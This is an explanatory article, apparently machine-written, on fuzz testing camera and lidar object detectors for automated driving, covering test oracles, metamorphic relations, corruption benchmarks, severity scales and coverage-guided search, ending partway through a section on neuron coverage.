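# Fuzz testing of camera and lidar object detectors for automated driving

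## How an object detector is fuzz tested

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in a sensor recording and returns a list of the objects in it. Automated cars use detectors to locate the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles around them. Fuzz testing looks for errors in a program by running it on many random or altered inputs and checking each output automatically. To fuzz test a detector, the tester alters recorded street scenes, for example by blurring the picture, pasting in a pedestrian or deleting some of the laser measurements, and looks for changes after which the output is wrong. A perturbation is any deliberate change of this kind. A corruption is a perturbation that degrades the whole recording, as fog or noise does, but leaves the objects in the scene unchanged. The severity of a corruption is its strength, often set on a scale from 1 to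 5.

### What goes in and what comes out

A camera detector takes one image and, for each object it detects, returns a rectangular box around the object, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) represents this output as a set of triples (b, l, c), for box, label and confidence.

A lidar detector works on a point cloud instead. The lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and one sweep yields many thousands of points in 3D space. The detector's boxes are cuboids with a position, a size and a heading. Some detectors take in both an image and a point cloud. With either sensor, the rest of the driving software typically ignores boxes whose confidence is below some cut-off, so it may ignore a pedestrian detected with confidence 0.2.

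Boxes rarely match exactly, so testers need to measure how closely they match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, the original and shifted boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. Testers commonly accept a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one passes. The same 20-pixel shift gives an IoU of zero for a distant pedestrian whose box is only 20 pixels wide.

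Average precision (AP) summarizes how well a detector's boxes match the real objects over a whole set of images. For example, a small test set might contain three pedestrians, and the detector might return four boxes with confidences 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, of which the boxes at 0.95 and 0.70 each match a different pedestrian. As the confidence cut-off is lowered, the boxes are counted one at a time in that order. Precision, the share of counted boxes that are right, is then 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Recall, the share of real pedestrians found, is 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common convention uses the best precision at each recall level or any higher one, which gives an AP of 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.56. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP. A fall in AP shows that the detector's results got worse, but not which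 pedestrian it stopped finding.

### From crashing programs to wrong boxes

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dialled in to his office computer during a thunderstorm. Noise on the telephone line put garbage characters into his commands, which crashed ordinary programs. His students then did the same thing deliberately. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) tested 88 utility programs on seven versions of UNIX with streams of random characters, which crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the programs, depending on the version.

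Every test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the output is correct. Miller and his students used a very coarse one that failed a program only if it crashed or hung, without checking what it printed. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the same university, illustrates the limitation with a Java compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin and passes because it does not crash.

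That oracle is nearly useless for a detector. The network returns a list of boxes for any image of the right size, even random noise, and an empty list is a valid output, so a run that misses a pedestrian looks normal from the outside.

Robotics engineers faced a version of this problem before most detector testers did. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of testing 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries at Carnegie Mellon University, and analyses more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. The testing tool intercepted messages between the parts of a running system and replaced single values with exceptional ones, such as "not a number" (NaN), which marks the result of a failed calculation. In one robot, a speed of NaN bypassed the speed limit. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the software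 never detected that the robot was too fast, and the robot kept accelerating.

A system can break a safety rule without crashing, so Hutchison and colleagues also monitored safety rules, such as a ban on moving while the emergency stop is engaged. Crashes and hangs made up about 69% of the bugs in their data, partly because many of the systems had no safety specification and could be checked only for crashes and hangs. In one system with a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang.

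The comparison with detectors is limited. The team judged that simple checks on incoming values would have prevented most of these bugs, and that only 14 were beyond such checks. But a blurred photograph passes every check of that kind because its pixel values are all in range, even though it no longer shows the street accurately.

### The loop

Modern fuzzers mostly alter existing inputs, because purely random ones rarely get past a program's first checks.

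1. Choose a seed, the input to start from. This is usually a recorded image or lidar sweep, often with labels that human annotators have drawn.
2. Perturb it, and record the perturbation and its settings so that someone else can repeat the test.
3. Run the detector on the altered input.
4. Apply the oracle to the output.
5. Keep the input if the output breaks the oracle's rule. Otherwise discard it, or return it to the pool of seeds if it looks promising.
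6. Repeat until the time or the money runs out.

Much of the difference between fuzzers is in how they decide which inputs are promising. Conventional fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, and some detector fuzzers use a comparable coverage measure for neural networks. The simplest fuzzers use no feedback and apply a fixed list of perturbations.

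*Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) treats a test case as a sensor reading paired with its expected interpretation, so the perturbation in step 2 has to produce both a new reading and the interpretation expected for it. Adding fog leaves the expected boxes unchanged, while pasting in a car adds a box. If the tester doesn't know how a change affects the expected interpretation, the altered image has no label to check the detector's output against.

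### Three oracles

The problem of obtaining that right answer with little effort is called the oracle problem. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists it among the main bottlenecks in testing automated driving. Detector testers usually avoid it in one of three ways.

The tester can compare the detector's boxes with stored labels, which are the boxes annotators drew on the original recording. This is the most direct check, but the labels take a lot of work to produce. Woodlief and colleagues cite an average of more than 90 minutes of human work per image for one driving dataset with pixel-by-pixel annotation. The labels can also be wrong. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of German street recordings, and report in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025)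 that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 driving scenes in a dataset from the company Lyft.

The size of this problem depends heavily on what one counts. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven KITTI classes and found missing boxes equal to 57.4% of the original number of labels. That count includes tiny objects and regions that the KITTI annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". The figure falls to 2.4% when restricted to objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed. This stricter figure seems the better guide for a tester who cares about people near the car. Correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely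 the same, so a comparison between two detectors is more reliable than either score alone.

**Metamorphic relations.** A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. It needs no labels. Wang and Su insert an extra object into an image i, away from the existing ones, to get a new image i′. Their rule is

E( d(i), d(i′) − (b_o, l_o, c_o) ) = True

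where d(i) is the detector's output on the original, the subtracted triple is its output for the inserted object, and E is a test of equality. In words, adding a car on the left should not make the cyclist on the right disappear. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns cars that share their lidar data, also requires that the detector find an inserted object and report nothing where the tester deleted one.

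Detected boxes shift by a pixel or two between nearly identical inputs. *MultiTest* (2024), which presents a tool for detectors that combine camera and lidar, warns that requiring strictly equal outputs would therefore cause many false alarms. Wang and Su instead treat the output on the original image as the labels and require an mAP of 100%, which allows small shifts as long as the IoU stays above the threshold.

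A relation can also be false for a given change. *DeepTest* (2017), which tested networks that steer a car from camera images, started from the idea that the steering angle should stay about the same when the image changes. But a large enough rotation changes the correct angle too, so the testers reported bugs only for changes such as rain, fog and small rotations, and still looked for false alarms by hand. Testing with relations can also overlook real errors at any tolerance setting, because a detector that misses a pedestrian both before and after the change satisfies the relation.

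A tester can find errors by running two or more detectors on the same input and flagging any object that one detects and another does not. This requires neither labels nor a prediction of how a perturbation should change the output. But detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same pedestrian, in which case the tester has nothing to flag. When the detectors disagree, someone still has to determine which is wrong.

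### One image through the loop

The numbers in this example are invented. The seed is a frame from a car's front camera with one pedestrian, whose stored label is a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. The perturbation is motion blur, the confidence cut-off is 0.5, and the oracle is the stored label with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Blur severity | Confidence | Sideways shift of the box | IoU with the label | Verdict |
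|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 4 pixels | 0.82 | pass |
| 2 | 0.74 | 6 pixels | 0.74 | pass |
| 3 | 0.55 | 10 pixels | 0.60 | pass |
| 4 | 0.31 | 10 pixels | 0.60 | fail |

At severity 4, the box is still in an acceptable place, but its confidence has dropped below the cut-off, so the pedestrian counts as missed. The fuzzer saves this image with its settings. A guided fuzzer might also keep the severity 3 version as a new seed, since adding a little rain to the blur could be enough to make the detector miss the pedestrian.

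Suppose the annotators had overlooked this pedestrian. The label oracle would have recorded the correct box on the clean image as a false detection and the miss at severity 4 as a pass. A metamorphic relation between the clean and blurred images would still have caught the miss. A second detector would have exposed it only if it had detected the pedestrian despite the blur.

### What a failing input is worth

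The saved image is a failing input, meaning a test input on which the detector's output breaks the oracle's rule. Thousands of these are easy to produce, and the count means little. Wang and Su report 38,345 failing images across eight detectors, but 9,386 of them are hardly independent, because they were made by taking an inserted object that had already caused an error and moving it closer to the other objects in the same scene.

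An engineer wants to find a failure mode, which is a describable condition under which the detector fails more often than elsewhere, including on inputs the fuzzer never tried. For example, "frame 212 at blur severity 4" is a single failing input, while "at blur severity 4 the detector misses 30% of pedestrians less than 60 pixels high and 5% of taller ones" (invented numbers again) would be a failure mode if it also held on new images.

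In ordinary software, tracing a failure to its cause is comparatively straightforward. Miller and colleagues traced their crashes to mistakes in the source code and grouped them by kind. Where a system allowed it, Hutchison and colleagues replayed the log of a failed run with fewer and fewer messages until only those needed for the failure remained. They then worked out which fields in those messages mattered and what values they had to take. A neural network has no faulty line of code to find, so a claim about what makes a detector fail has to be statistical.

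The source of a perturbation also matters. An adversary designs an input to make the detector fail, for example by computing a faint pattern of pixel changes or a printed sticker that suppresses the "pedestrian" output. Success proves that such an input exists, which is what one needs to know about deliberate attacks, but we learn very little from it about how often rain or dirt on the lens will cause the same failure. Fuzz testing with plausible changes aims at realistic inputs, which a real sensor could have recorded in some real scene. Woodlief and colleagues point out that a failure on any other kind of input is probably a false alarm, so testers put effort into checking that an edited image is realistic.

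Still, people misjudge which inputs are plausible. The Carnegie Mellon team reported that a robot arm would accept an unbounded negative angle and could strike its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. They fixed the bug after triggering it by accident on the real robot a few weeks later, which wrecked an expensive part of the arm.

The tests described so far are offline tests, which run on recorded data, so the output has no effect on what the sensors record next. They suit a detector taken by itself, since it turns one input into one output and the tester can alter the recording freely. Hutchison and colleagues found more than half of their bugs by testing parts of systems separately, often with altered logs. They also explain that this method stops working once a system reacts to the results of its own actions, because an altered log no longer fits what the system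 would have done. If the car brakes, for example, the next image will differ from the recorded one. In a closed-loop test, the output controls a real or simulated vehicle and so changes the next input. This kind of test is needed to find out whether missing a pedestrian in one blurred frame makes the car stop late or has no effect because the next frame is sharp.

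## Fixed corruptions of recorded camera images

The simplest fuzzers for camera detectors apply every corruption on a fixed list to every labelled image at every severity. With 15 corruptions and five severities, 500 recorded images become 37,500 test images. The stored labels still apply, so the tester can score each batch using AP, the same metric used for the clean images. Two laboratories that use the same images and list can also compare results directly, which is harder when a search algorithm picks different perturbations for each detector.

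However, the list contains only the corruptions somebody thought of, and some of them are much cruder than the real effects.

### Blur and noise

A digital image is a grid of numbers, here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and the weights determine the kind of blur. In Gaussian blur, a neighbour r pixels away gets a weight proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so a larger σ spreads the average more widely. Motion blur averages along a line, as if the camera had moved while the shutter was open. Defocus blur averages over a small disc.

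Averaging reduces contrast most for thin objects. Suppose a distant pedestrian's leg is one pixel wide, with a brightness of 0.2 against a pavement of 0.8. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours turns the dark pixel into three pixels of (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6, and the contrast drops from 0.6 to 0.2. A nearby pedestrian's leg, ten pixels wide, keeps its full contrast except at the edges.

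Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel:

I′ = I + n

where I is the original brightness and n comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². Values that end up below 0 or above 1 are cut off at those limits. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at the sensor, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

### Haze depends on distance

The standard formula for haze describes light travelling through air full of droplets or dust:

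I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, and I is its brightness in haze. A is the brightness of the haze, which is close to that of the sky at the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d to the object in metres and on the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker haze. As t falls, more of the pixel's brightness comes from the haze.

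For example, a dark coat has J = 0.2 and is seen through haze with A = 0.9 and β = 0.02 per metre. At 10 metres, t = exp(−0.2) = 0.819, so the coat's pixel value becomes 0.2 × 0.819 + 0.9 × 0.181 = 0.327. At 100 metres, t = exp(−2) = 0.135 and it becomes 0.805, nearly as bright as the haze. The table also includes a grey wall just behind the coat.

| Distance | t | Coat (J = 0.2) | Wall (J = 0.6) | Difference |
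|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 10 m | 0.819 | 0.327 | 0.654 | 0.327 |
| 100 m | 0.135 | 0.805 | 0.859 | 0.054 |

The term A(1 − t) is the same for both surfaces, so the difference between them shrinks to t times its original value. A detector needs that difference to find the person's outline.

Many corruption tools have no distance data and apply one value of t to the whole image. With t = 0.5 everywhere, both pedestrians lose half their contrast. Real haze of the thickness above would reduce the near pedestrian's contrast by 18% and the far one's by 86%, so the uniform value degrades near, easy cases too much and distant, hard ones too little. The documentation of NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, part of a toolkit for robustness testing, warns of missed detections, especially of small targets and those with little texture. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark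 for finding people in drone images, cites earlier work in which corruptions that account for the scene's geometry exposed failures that uniform filters missed.

### Person detectors in faint haze

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues tested several then state-of-the-art person detectors in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018). Besides ordinary perturbations, they introduced haze and defocus effects that depend on distance, which they obtained from stereo images.

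A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side, and an object at distance d appears shifted between them by fB/d pixels, where B is the gap between the lenses and f is the focal length in pixels. With B = 0.3 metres and f = 1,000 pixels (illustrative values), the shift is 30 pixels at 10 metres and 3 pixels at 100 metres. An error of up to one pixel hardly affects the distance calculated for the near object, but for the far one it can give a distance from 75 to 150 metres, and so a t from 0.22 to 0.05 in the haze above. Even haze computed from stereo depth is therefore least accurate at long range, where haze matters most.

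Defocus also varies with distance. In the usual model of a lens, a point at distance d spreads into a disc whose diameter is proportional to |1/d − 1/d₀|, where d₀ is the focus distance. A pedestrian can therefore be sharp while the building behind them is blurred, which a uniform blur filter cannot reproduce.

Pezzementi and colleagues found cases where both ordinary and distance-based perturbations made performance collapse, even though people would barely notice the changes. A co-author's announcement of the paper, *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), includes the worst images for one neural-network detector, MS-CNN, under moderate blur and haze. The detector's confidence in the person fell so far that keeping the detection would have required a much lower cut-off, which would have increased the number of false detections per image by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.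 If the original cut-off produced one false person in every 1,000 images, the lower one would produce between 1 and 100 in each image, too many for a car to drive safely. These images were chosen because they showed the largest change, so they prove that a collapse can happen but don't indicate how often it does.

The team also found that tests without distance data could in some cases predict robustness to the distance-based effects. This is useful because many image collections lack stereo pairs. Since it works only in some cases, a tester who relies on flat filters should check at least a sample against the distance-based version.

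### Fifteen corruptions, five severities

A year later, a group at the University of Tübingen turned the design into a public benchmark. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted 15 corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had assembled for image classifiers: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Developers are not allowed to train detectors on any of these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector performs in conditions it was not trained on.

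The main score is the mean performance under corruption,

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

where P(c, s) is the detector's AP under corruption c at severity s. Dividing mPC by the AP on clean images gives the share of performance that the detector keeps. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015 that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. PASCAL VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes consists of street scenes.

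| Images | Training | Clean AP | Mean AP under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | standard | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| PASCAL VOC | standard + stylised | 80.4 | 56.2 | 70% |
| COCO | standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| COCO | standard + stylised | 34.6 | 20.4 | 59% |
| Cityscapes | standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Cityscapes | standard + stylised | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% |

With standard training, the detector kept about 60% of its clean score on PASCAL, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. The PASCAL figure somewhat overstates its robustness, because that score accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the other two also average over stricter thresholds. But COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure and start from almost the same clean AP, so scoring cannot explain the gap between them. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes, which is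 consistent with the effects of blur and haze.

Using a larger network to turn pixels into features raised the share of accuracy that detectors kept on corrupted COCO images from 50% to 57%. More elaborate versions of the part that draws the boxes left that share at about 50%, apparently because a better box-drawing stage can do little with features that are already damaged.

The rows marked "stylised" are for networks trained on repainted images. Michaelis and colleagues repainted each training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the shapes and labels but removes the original textures. They then trained on the original and repainted images together so that the network would rely less on texture. On Cityscapes, this raised mean AP under corruption by 41% and lowered clean AP by 0.1 points. Training on repainted images alone reduced clean AP to 28.5. The best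 version still lost more than half of its clean AP on corrupted street scenes.

### Detectors since then

Newer detectors still lose accuracy as corruption becomes more severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) includes tests on COCO of three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process the image in a single pass, and of RT-DETR, which uses the transformer architecture. All four lost accuracy steadily, so the weakness is not limited to one type of network.

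*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied 59 kinds of degradation at five levels to 5,000 COCO images. Its main results are for the detector YOLOv10-m, whose accuracy generally fell more under corruptions in the style of the 2019 benchmark than under distortions that image-quality researchers had designed for studies of human viewers. Simulated camera and system faults produced abrupt failures that the usual corruptions do not represent well. A detector could therefore do well on the 15 standard corruptions and still fail when a camera component breaks.

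Both studies used everyday photographs instead of street scenes, and the newest detector they tested, YOLO11, dates from 2024. They are good evidence that the weakness persists, but they don't show whether it is still as severe on the road as it was in 2019.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, object that testing at fixed levels cannot show the intensity at which a detector starts to fail. They raise the intensity from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%, record the first intensity at which the detector's output differs from its output on the clean image, and average this over 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras. A higher average means a more robust detector. They call one of the four models they tested Detectron2, which is the name of a software library of detectors.

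| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70% | 61% | 59% | 54% |
| Rain | 62% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Snow | 37% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Shadow | 51% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Sun flare | 84% | 53% | 50% | 55% |
| Brighter | 100% | 25% | 24% | 17% |
| Darker | 99% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| Average | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

The oldest architecture did far better than the others, and the two YOLO versions performed almost equally despite being released years apart. But the test is small and its oracle is lenient. Pettersen and Zhu consider only the best-recognized object in each image and compare it with the detector's own output on the uncorrupted image. This metamorphic check ignores any pedestrian the detector missed from the start. Confidence settings might also explain part of the wide gap for brightness, 100% against 17 to 25%.

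All four detectors lost confidence sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow, then partly recovered as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the snow program, which seems to change the image abruptly at its lowest setting. Because the method records the first failure, a jump at the first step can determine the score for the whole condition, so some of the detectors' apparent weakness to snow may come from the simulation.

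Pettersen and Zhu also suggest reading the averages as operating limits, though they recommend taking the spread into account. On this reading, Faster R-CNN is unreliable above 70% fog, which is too generous a limit. The standard deviation across images was 18 points, so if the values follow a bell curve, about one image in six fails before the fog reaches 52%.

In another February 2026 study, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, used a driving simulator to measure how well five detectors recognized stop signs. They checked the findings only qualitatively, with recordings from a real vehicle. Fog and a low sun impaired recognition most, and the effect grew with distance to the object. They calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs 26 metres to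 stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. In their example of haze, a sign keeps 60% of its contrast at 26 metres and 36% at 51 metres. Bad weather can therefore require a car to detect a sign from farther away while also making the sign harder to detect at that distance.

### How an average hides the worst corruption

Suppose detector A keeps 60% of its clean score under 14 corruptions and 5% under motion blur, while detector B keeps 55% under all 15. A's average is (14 × 60 + 5) / 15, or about 56%, so A ranks above B even though it fails almost completely under motion blur.

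Pettersen and Zhu's table shows a similar pattern. YOLOv11s scores higher than YOLOv5s on average (43.5% to 43.0%) but lower in snow, the worst condition for both (15% to 19%). Choosing by average would therefore favor the detector with the lower minimum score, though the caveat about the snow program applies.

A higher average after retraining can also hide a lower score in one type of weather. Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that a student racing team had trained to find cones around a track. Retraining on synthetic bad weather raised the average score from 83.9% to 89.6%, but in snow the original detector scored 72.4% and the best retrained one scored only 69.7%.

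The average also depends on which corruptions are on the list. A list with three kinds of noise and one kind of fog counts a weakness to noise three times and a weakness to fog once, and the formula doesn't reflect how often a car meets either. In the preprint *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, Hsiang and Chen (2023) criticize existing benchmarks for ignoring such overlap and propose measuring the similarity between corruptions and dropping near-duplicates. This saves computing time and makes the average fairer, but an average can still hide a weakness to one corruption. A table with one row per corruption, and ideally one column per severity, shows that weakness and takes little extra space.

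### Synthetic weather and real weather

A detector that fails in simulated snow might work well in real snow, or the reverse. Michaelis and colleagues checked this with BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos with weather labels. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on real images of other weather conditions. Separately, they trained it on daytime images and tested it on nighttime images.

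| Test | AP in familiar conditions | AP in the new condition | Same, with stylised images added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The detector's performance barely dropped on real images labelled "rainy", but many of them show only a wet road. Hsiang and Chen report the same labelling fault and add that the labels don't distinguish drizzle from a downpour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about heavy rain or against synthetic tests.

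The last column shows that stylised training, which had helped against the synthetic corruptions, also helped in real rain, snow and darkness. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. However, the gain was 5 AP points on corrupted Cityscapes and only 0.4 to 1 point on the real images. A synthetic benchmark may therefore help to choose between two training methods, but these data do not support a claim such as "this detector keeps 47% of its performance in bad weather".

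They report a third comparison on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog of three thicknesses, designed to be as realistic as possible, to the street scenes. AP fell from 36.4 without fog to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. Training with stylised images raised AP in the thickest fog from 18.7 to 26.2. This test is harder and better specified than a flat fog filter, and β can in principle be measured outdoors. However, the fog is still computed, so the comparison shows agreement between two simulations.

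A cleaner comparison would show the same street with and without the weather. In BDD100K, the snowy and clear images come from different places with different traffic, so the scores mix the effect of snow with that of the scene. Image pairs that differ only in the weather are hard to get. Hsiang and Chen describe how one group photographed scenes through a wet pane of glass held 3 to 5 centimetres in front of the camera, and again through a dry one. The real drops bend light correctly, but nothing in the scene can move between the two shots, and the photographer cannot control the size or number of the drops. Another group rebuilt street scenes in 3D and computed the drops on the windscreen, which took three minutes per KITTI image.

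### What a severity level means

The numbers 1 to 5 are labels for settings that a programmer chose, and level 3 of one corruption need not match level 3 of another. Becker and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing each corrupted image with its original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for brightness values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(e)

where e is the root-mean-square difference between the two images. A lower PSNR means a stronger change. At level 3, Gaussian noise had a PSNR of 15.8 decibels and JPEG compression 26.7, which correspond to e of about 0.16 and 0.05. The same nominal level thus stood for a change more than three times as large.

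Even within one corruption, a higher level is not always stronger. Frost was slightly weaker at level 4 than at level 3 by this measure. Elastic distortion, which stretches and bends the image, was much stronger at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. It also invalidates the oracle, because it moves the objects but not their labels. Part of the lost AP therefore comes from correct boxes that don't match the outdated labels.

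Replacing the levels with PSNR would not solve the problem, because the size of a pixel change poorly predicts its effect on a detector. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions with larger pixel changes tended, if anything, to do less harm. Fog alters every pixel but leaves local structure in place, while impulse noise alters few pixels but severely reduces detector performance. Becker and colleagues therefore present their measurements to describe each level, not to predict its difficulty.

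Another approach sets the limit by what people can do. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues in work led from the University of Toronto, proposes that a detector should withstand any change that would not affect a person's perception. The tester first uses research on human vision to identify a kind of change that people tolerate, such as noise, and then defines it with a formula that includes a strength setting. Finally, the tester searches for the strongest setting that people still tolerate, and the detector has to cope with everything up to that point. A change that nobody can see qualifies automatically, but for a visible one, such as moderate fog, the tester must argue separately that people still recognize the objects.

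Asking people about every image would be slow, so Hu and colleagues used a formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, to estimate whether people would see a corruption. For one street image from BDD100K, it classed Gaussian noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. They then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran the detector YOLOv4, which labelled a road sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the clean image. Under their rule, the output must stay the same, so both differences count as violations, although the second was an improvement.

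The upper limit in this example seems too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, which anyone would notice and which is comparable to levels 4 and 5 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise as Becker and colleagues measured it. The noise that made YOLOv4 fail had a standard deviation of 0.03, so the failure is still valid, but the example suggests that the formula needs checking against what people can see before its limits go into a safety requirement. With that check, the proposal has an advantage over levels 1 to 5, because a failure below the limit means that the detector missed something a person would have seen.

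A limit like this is useful on the road only if the car can detect when conditions exceed it. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 camera corruptions at five severities, includes a baseline model that estimates how degraded an image is. Its estimates correlated fairly well with the actual degradation for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73). The correlations were about 0.1 for JPEG compression and defocus, and slightly negative for sensor noise, the kind of change that impaired YOLOv4.

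## Guided searches for failing images

A fixed list covers each corruption at a handful of strengths, but real images often combine several changes, and there are quickly too many combinations to test. If a car has six cameras and the tester varies hue, saturation and brightness separately in each image, there are 18 settings. Testing every combination of five values per setting would take 5¹⁸ runs of the detector, or about 3.8 trillion. The tester therefore has to pick a sample, either at random or with a guided search, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next perturbation.

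Random sampling works well when failures are common. If a share p of the permitted settings makes the detector fail, N random tries find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 2,000 tries, this comes to 86% for p = 0.1% but only 18% for p = 0.01%.

A guided search can find failures faster than random sampling if a measurement such as the detector's confidence changes before the detector fails. In the earlier example of the blurred pedestrian, the confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.55 while the detector still found the pedestrian, so adding more blur was a sensible next step. If the confidence stays high until the settings reach a narrow band where the detector misses the pedestrian, it can't guide the search, which will probably do no better than random sampling. A fair test of whether guidance helps gives both methods the same number of detector runs.

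### Neuron coverage

Running new code is a sensible goal for a conventional fuzzer, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks. A network consists of neurons, each of which calculates one number, its activation, from numbers earlier in the network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

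Here is a toy network with four neurons, three test images and a threshold of 0.5:

| Neuron | Image A | Image B | Image C | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | yes |

Image A alone covers one of the four neurons, or 25%. Image B raises coverage to 50% and image C to 75%, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep B and C as seeds for further changes. It would keep them even if the detector's boxes on both were perfect, because coverage does not measure whether the output is right. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, since the same three images cover all four neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and only one at 0.75.

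*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, traces the method to DeepXplore in 2017. DeepXplore ran several networks on the same image and altered the image both to make them disagree and to activate new neurons. DeepTest, the test of steering networks described earlier, needed only one network because it used metamorphic relations as its oracle. It used coverage to choose which changes, such as blurring and shifting, to combine. TensorFuzz (2019) compared activation patterns instead of counting activated neurons. It stored the patterns from earlier inputs and kept a new input if its pattern was more than a set distance from every stored one.

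### Does coverage help a person detector?

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tried the method on YOLOv3, an older YOLO detector, with photographs of crowds from the CrowdHuman dataset. They trained the detector on 10,000 images, used another 5,000 to find failures and kept 4,370 for the final evaluation.

They counted a perturbed image as a bug if the detector's performance on it dropped significantly:

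mAP(perturbed) / mAP(original) ≤ α

with α set to either 0.6 or 0.3. If the score drops from 0.80 to 0.40, for example, the ratio is 0.5, which is a bug at α = 0.6 but not at the stricter 0.3. In the coverage-guided version, the perturbed image also had to have higher coverage than the original. Besides plain neuron coverage, they tried a variant that counts activations outside the range seen in training and another that counts only those above that range.

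The perturbation program randomly changed brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, applied filters such as smoothing, mirrored the image and shifted it by up to two pixels. An automatic check rejected images that had changed too much to be recognizable. The program then stretched and cropped the rest and adjusted the labels to match. After three rounds with 1,000 sampled images each, it spent five more rounds perturbing the images that had caused errors, because the team assumed they were likely to cause more. In a separate experiment, the team used adversarial images, computed in advance to flood the detector's output with false boxes.

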